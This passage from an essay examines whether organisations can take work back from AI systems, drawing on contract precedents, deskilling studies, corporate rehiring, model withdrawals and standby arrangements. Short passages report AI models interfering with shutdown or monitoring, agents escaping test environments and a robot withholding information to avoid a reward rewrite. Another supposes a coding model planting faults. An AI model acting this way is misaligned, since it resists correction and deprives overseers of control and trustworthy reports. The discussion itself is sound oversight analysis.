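If the insurer keeps some claims staff, or has a second model ready, stopping might cost it 5 instead of 20. Deferring to the human would then be worthwhile even if the human were wrong almost a fifth of the time. These preparations therefore make the insurer's right to stop easier to use, and give a system that cares about the insurer's interests more reason to respect that right.

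### Where an AI system differs from a contractor

The robot in the game has no interests of its own, whereas a contractor wants to be paid. Software is also easy to copy and works quickly. These differences limit how far the contract precedents apply to AI.

#### Nobody owes the system a settlement

A customer that shuts down an AI system does not have to compensate the system for past work or lost profits, though it may still owe the supplier money under their contract. In contract terminations, however, the settlement was often the smaller obstacle. For the agency with the half-built records system, the bigger extra cost was the replacement, which it would have to pay for even if it owed no settlement.

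Payment also helps a customer get cooperation from a departing contractor, such as a careful handover. An AI system does not need to be paid to release its logs, but somebody must have arranged to record them. The prospect of losing money can also deter a contractor from poor work, as in Lerner and Malmendier's model.

Trying to deter an AI system in this way could backfire. A system that acts to avoid replacement has a reason to hide its mistakes from the people who might replace it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a version of this problem, in which a robot predicts that people may rewrite its reward function and withholds information to preserve the existing one. The insurer would probably do better with a system that gains nothing from staying in use.

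#### Copies can restart, but they can also fail together

Terminated contracts are hard to revive, but a developer can restart an AI model from stored files, and a customer can sometimes return to an earlier version after a bad update. People can therefore pause an AI system on weaker evidence than they would need to terminate a contract, as long as they can manage without its work in the meantime. Pausing the insurer's agent for a week would leave the agent unchanged but create a week's backlog of unsettled claims.

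Standby arrangements are harder to share when customers use copies of the same AI model. Ten customers with different suppliers might share one standby team, but if all ten use the same model, one fault can affect them all on the same day. Switching to another copy would not help, because it would have the same fault. A customer can also stop only the copies it controls, so the insurer can switch off its own agent but not a rival's agent that runs the same model.

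#### AI acts faster than notice periods

A PFI authority may have to wait 90 days for the lenders, which would be too long with an AI agent that can do a great deal of damage in a minute or two. Halting the agent quickly is only part of the answer, because people also need time to notice the problem and decide what to do.

Suppose the agent takes two actions a second. Monitors take five minutes to spot a fault, a manager takes ten minutes to decide, and the system takes 35 seconds to halt:

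(300 + 600 + 35) × 2 = 1,870 actions

The halt itself accounts for only 70 of these. An automatic pause that did not wait for the manager would prevent 1,200, far more than an instant off switch would.

OpenAI automatically pauses one of its research models when it reaches the internet, and alerts staff at the same time. This resembles a step-in clause with a list of triggers, except that nobody has to send a notice. Someone must still choose the triggers in advance. The automatic monitor also acts as the judge in the off-switch game, deciding whether the system should stop. If stopping causes large losses, even a few false alarms can make the monitor worse than having none.

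#### Courts and reputation restrain companies

Contractors usually leave when a customer uses its right to remove them. G4S accepted the takeover of Birmingham prison, and National Express ran its trains until the day of the handover. Both had other government contracts to protect, and a court could have enforced the customer's rights. Contractors can still be obstructive; for example, some PFI companies ignored requests for information.

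Unlike a contractor, an AI system has no assets for a court to seize and no other contracts to lose. Some AI models have interfered with people's attempts to shut them down or monitor them. Courts and markets can, however, restrain the company behind a model, and the company can then change the model or its safeguards. California, for instance, sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards.

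Litigation is slow. In Anthropic's case, six months passed between the president's order and Lin's final ruling on whether the order was lawful. A court could later decide whether the insurer was entitled to suspend its agent and who should pay for the wrongly approved claims. But it could not stop the agent that afternoon if the off switch failed, so the insurer needs to test the switch before relying on it.

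## Whether people can take back work that AI does

To take back claims work from an AI agent, an insurer must be able to notice faults, stop the agent and settle claims without it. Noticing faults requires someone who knows what a good claims decision looks like and checks enough of the agent's decisions to find the bad ones. A working off switch can stop the agent in seconds, but that person also needs the authority to use it. The insurer then needs people or another system that can settle claims at roughly the agent's pace.

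Most principals in the contract cases could stop the operation, and several, such as the Post Office, knew that something was wrong. They most often lacked a way to carry on without the operator.

Work could be even harder to take back from AI. In the British rail takeovers, most of the staff stayed, but a company that removes an AI agent doesn't gain any staff who were already doing the work.

### Bainbridge's argument

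Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and people had to take over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a plant because they thought people were unreliable, but they left people the jobs they did not know how to automate, which tended to be the difficult ones.

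Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long time watching a computer do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong with the plant, and they then need more skill than they do in normal running.

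The person taking over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. At the insurer, a claims handler who replaced the agent would need to find out which claims it had partly settled and what it had told customers.

People who only monitor a machine are poorly prepared to take over its work. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An industrial plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Keeping a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer also makes decisions faster than a person can and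 uses more information, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice. The paper is a short argument based on studies of industrial operators, and it does not measure how quickly people lose a skill.

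### Evidence from medicine

The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The clinics turned it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

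The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result.

The fall in detection rates has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could see more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have rushed, but the clinics had not recorded how long each examination took. The clinics with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, as they would if their earlier rates had been partly luck. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that detection of advanced adenomas did not significantly decline, which is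 hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial is better suited to the question because it followed doctors after they stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

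| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, but their results do not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

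Other evidence points away from skill loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later got better results, though the study included only six doctors.

Even if the Polish result is right, the doctors working alone still found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before. A hospital that lost its AI tool could go on performing colonoscopies the next day, which is far more than the Post Office could do without Fujitsu. But this AI only points at polyps, and the doctor still does the whole procedure. Claims handlers get no practice if an AI agent settles every claim, so these trials are weak evidence of how much they would forget.

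Aviation is the usual comparison. Fortune (2025), reporting on the Polish study, mentions earlier evidence that professionals in fields such as aviation had relied on automation in ways that reduced safety. But airlines make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and few employers do anything similar for office work.

### Evidence from programming

In programming, the clearer danger is that beginners never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI were not significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. People need to be able to read and debug code to notice mistakes in what AI has written.

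*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except those who had been on teams for elite competitions that ban AI. Those competitors may have used AI to supplement their practice while others used it to avoid practising, but the records cannot show what caused the difference.

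*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, though how much they had kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask for help, and results from an hour of puzzles may not apply to a career.

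The studies raise more concern about the next generation of workers than about this one. People who learned a job before AI seem to keep much of their ability for at least some months, particularly if they still do part of the work. But an employer that relies on them to take over from AI will have fewer of them as they retire.

### Companies that took work back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service workers. In August it withdrew the cuts and admitted an error, according to Information Age. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union had an interest in that account. Still, the bank had people who knew the job and could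 answer the phones while it reconsidered.

Ford had lost some of that knowledge. Charles Poon, its vice-president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed AI could replace experienced staff and still produce a high-quality product. Stan (2026) reports in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that veterans had left before passing on what they knew to the automated tools, which then amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws. Ford kept using the AI but rehired, hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers, and in June 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality.

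The payments company Klarna also gave only some of the work back to people. Its headcount had fallen from 5,500 to 3,400 while it promoted AI as a substitute for staff. In 2025 it began hiring people for customer service again, but a spokesperson said they would be a "small number" handling complex and sensitive cases.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common but don't establish how common. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that 40% of that group said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace. But 39% cited growing demand, which might have led them to hire anyway.

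In a mid-2026 survey by SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, 19.1% of American respondents said that their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the sample as 1,029 Americans and 1,007 Britons, all in work. If the American share held for all American workers, it would mean about 30 million people. Yet employers cited AI in fewer than 180,000 announced job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026. Announcements miss many cuts, but they are unlikely to miss 99% of them, so many respondents probably understood the question loosely.

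The best figures on cost come from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a February survey of 600 human resources staff who had made layoffs in the previous year. For 30.9%, bringing roles back cost more than cutting them had saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% saved money overall. Careerminds sells support for laid-off workers, so it benefits if layoffs look difficult. One of its headings claims that 75% of organisations lost money, but its own figures show that only 30.9% did.

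In the same survey, 32.9% said they had lost critical skills, and about half had rehired within six months. A company can put up with a poor chatbot until new staff arrive, but hospitals and payroll departments cannot wait half a year for them.

Employers may have to pay more to get people back. Of the workers in SHL's survey who had been asked to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise. But *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects half of the layoffs attributed to AI to be reversed either offshore or at lower pay. Both could happen, because a worker who alone knows how a process runs can charge for coming back, much like the owner of the coal mine, while an employer can fill a routine job more cheaply elsewhere.

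All of these companies could still hire people with the right experience. If a whole industry automated the same job for 20 years, an employer that wanted to give the work back to people would find few with that experience, whatever it offered to pay.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

A developer can also struggle to withdraw a model because its users object. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing older models, including the popular GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that users got no notice. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for people on the $20-a-month plan. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August every paying user had it back and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

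In its later announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them were building their own versions of the model.

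OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off and had a newer model ready, yet the first withdrawal lasted only days. The reversal committed OpenAI to running the older model for another six months, at a cost it has not published. OpenAI was only replacing an old product, and it might have resisted the complaints if keeping GPT-4o had put people at serious risk. The second withdrawal went better, after most users had already switched, which suggests that a developer should help users switch before it has an urgent reason to withdraw a model.

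### Could AI laboratories work without AI?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the people responsible for overriding the most capable models depend on AI in their own work. No laboratory seems to have published a test of how well it could manage without AI.

Slower progress would probably be the smaller problem. If AI tripled each engineer's output, losing it would return the laboratory to roughly its pace of a few years ago, which was fast enough to build the earlier models. Its managers could accept that pace, though they might choose not to while competitors kept going.

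Maintaining existing code would be harder. At triple speed, two years of work with AI produce as much code as six years of work by hand. If engineers have only skimmed much of it, they would have to learn their own systems before they could safely repair them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, quotes a related warning from Anthropic that higher productivity may keep junior engineers from developing the skills needed to check AI-written code.

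OpenAI's 2026 pause is a weak test of whether people can take back work from AI, because it did not require staff to give up AI tools for their other work. A better test would be to time one team fixing a serious fault in an important system without AI. The result would matter most if the laboratory suspected its own coding model of planting faults, since it could not rely on that model to find them.

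### Using another model as the standby

A company may not need people who can do the work if it can switch to a different AI model. A second model is often the best backup available because it can start at full speed, costs little while idle, and doesn't lose skill from disuse. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude showed that moving the tools and habits built around a model can take months, but a customer can do much of that work in advance.

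A substitute model helps only if it does not have the same fault as the model it replaces. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If their faults were independent, the standby would also be faulty in only 2% of the cases where the first model failed. If half of all faults came from something the two had in common, it would be faulty in about 51% of those cases. Some faults are likely to be shared, because developers train their models on overlapping data with similar methods and sometimes run them in the same data centres. It is hard to say how many, and a customer can find only the faults it thinks to test for.

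Switching models also doesn't make people better able to judge the work. Suppose the insurer gives the same 10,000 claims to two models, and each wrongly approves or refuses 5% of them. When the models disagree, an employee decides. The table shows how many wrong decisions remain.

| Who settles disagreements | If the models' mistakes are independent | If half of each model's mistakes are shared |
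|---|---:|---:|
| Someone who is right 90% of the time | 120 | 300 |
| Someone who can only guess | 500 | 500 |

If a skilled person settles the models' disagreements, the second model cuts the errors from 500 to 120, or to 300 if the models share half their mistakes. If the person settling them can only guess, 500 errors remain, the same number as if the insurer always trusted the second model. The disagreements would alert the insurer to a problem, but nobody there could tell which model was right. A second model is therefore useful for taking over the work and for detecting problems, but the insurer still needs someone who understands claims.

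### Relying on the off switch

Some people would answer that safety requires only the ability to stop an AI system, which takes much less skill than running it. Bainbridge supports this up to a point, arguing that a process that is simple and cheap to shut down should be shut down automatically, without a skilled person intervening. An off switch is probably enough for an AI agent that writes marketing copy.

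An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so Bainbridge treats it as a process that someone has to stabilise. Many AI systems fall between processes like this and ones that can simply be shut down. An insurer can stop settling claims for a day, but after a month its customers will be unable to repair their cars. The skill it needs therefore depends on how long it expects the stop to last.

Someone also has to decide when to stop the system. A person who cannot tell a real fault from unusual but correct behaviour will stop it too often or leave it running too long. An automatic trigger helps with faults that somebody has foreseen, but it helps less with gradual decline. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls can hide such decline by correcting for it until the problem is beyond control, and therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that retries or works around errors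 without reporting them may look more reliable than one that halts and reports them, but people will take longer to discover the underlying problem.

### Retraining people

A company could let skills lapse and rebuild them when it needs them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the easiest kind of AI-related harm to reverse, at least in principle. The remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Ford's recovery also shows that a company can restore expertise fairly well when it can still hire experts.

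Retraining may take too long in an emergency, however. Suppose the insurer's agent settles 1,000 claims a day and a trained person settles 20. If the insurer has kept no trained staff and needs 12 weeks to hire and train 50 people, it will have 60,000 unsettled claims by the time they start. Those 50 people could keep up with new claims but not reduce the backlog.

The new staff would also need someone to teach them. Bainbridge points out that people gain this sort of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, and that classroom teaching without practice does little. An insurer that kept ten practised claims handlers could have them train the next 40, while one that kept only a manual would have to start with people who had never settled a claim.

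### What a standby arrangement would contain

A workable arrangement for the insurer would combine a second model with a small group of people who still do the job. The ten handlers would settle 200 ordinary claims a day, chosen at random. If they received only difficult claims, they would become less familiar with normal ones, which would be most of their work after the agent was stopped. The insurer could also check the agent's work on similar claims against the handlers' decisions.

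The handlers should do some of this without AI advice, and the insurer should measure how well they perform. Practice alone may not be enough, since the Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was unrealistic. A simulator can prepare people for rare events but not for faults nobody has imagined, so people also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

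The second supplier's model would process 50 claims a day in the background, without affecting customers, to test whether the model still worked with the insurer's current data and rules. Four times a year, the insurer would switch off its main agent for a day and have the second model and the handlers process claims instead. Regulators already ask banks for tested exit plans.

There seem to be no published figures for the cost of such an arrangement. To illustrate the scale, we can assume that a handler costs £45,000 a year, each model costs £1 a claim, and there are 250 working days a year.

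| Item | How it is calculated | Cost per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Claims handlers | 10 × £45,000 | £450,000 |
| Fees saved on the main agent | 200 claims a day × £1 × 250 | −£50,000 |
| Tests of the second model | 50 claims a day × £1 × 250 | £12,500 |
| Keeping the second model connected | Assumed | £60,000 |
| Rehearsals | 4 × £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | | £492,500 |

Settling every claim by hand would take 50 handlers and cost £2.25 million, while the agent costs £250,000. The standby would take about a quarter of the £2 million that automation saves. Managers under pressure to cut costs would probably cut the standby's handlers first, because they account for most of its cost. Without them the standby would cost under £100,000, but nobody would be able to judge the second model, or settle claims by hand if it had the same fault as the first.

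If the agent failed, the handlers could immediately start settling 200 urgent claims a day. If the insurer needed five working days to confirm that the second model was safe to use, the backlog would reach 4,000 claims, compared with 60,000 for the insurer that had to hire and train a new workforce.

### Work that no human organisation could match

The same arrangement would not work for an agent that settled 100,000 claims a day. Replacing the agent would take 5,000 people, and ten handlers could cover only 0.2% of the work. An organisation built around AI might never have employed that many people. A bank that screens card payments in a fraction of a second could not hand the screening to people, however many it employed, because they would be too slow.

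Such an organisation could still prepare to do less. The Ministry of Justice made Birmingham prison easier to run by moving 300 prisoners out. The insurer could decide in advance which claims to settle first, and the bank might fall back on simple fixed rules that blocked more legitimate payments but needed no AI. Both would provide a worse service for a time, which customers would accept more readily if they were warned beforehand.

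Work that people cannot do or check at any speed is even harder to take back. Keeping staff in practice doesn't help if they never had the skill, and they would find a second model capable of the work just as hard to judge. The remaining safeguard is to limit how much depends on the system. Bainbridge similarly concluded that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build them if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
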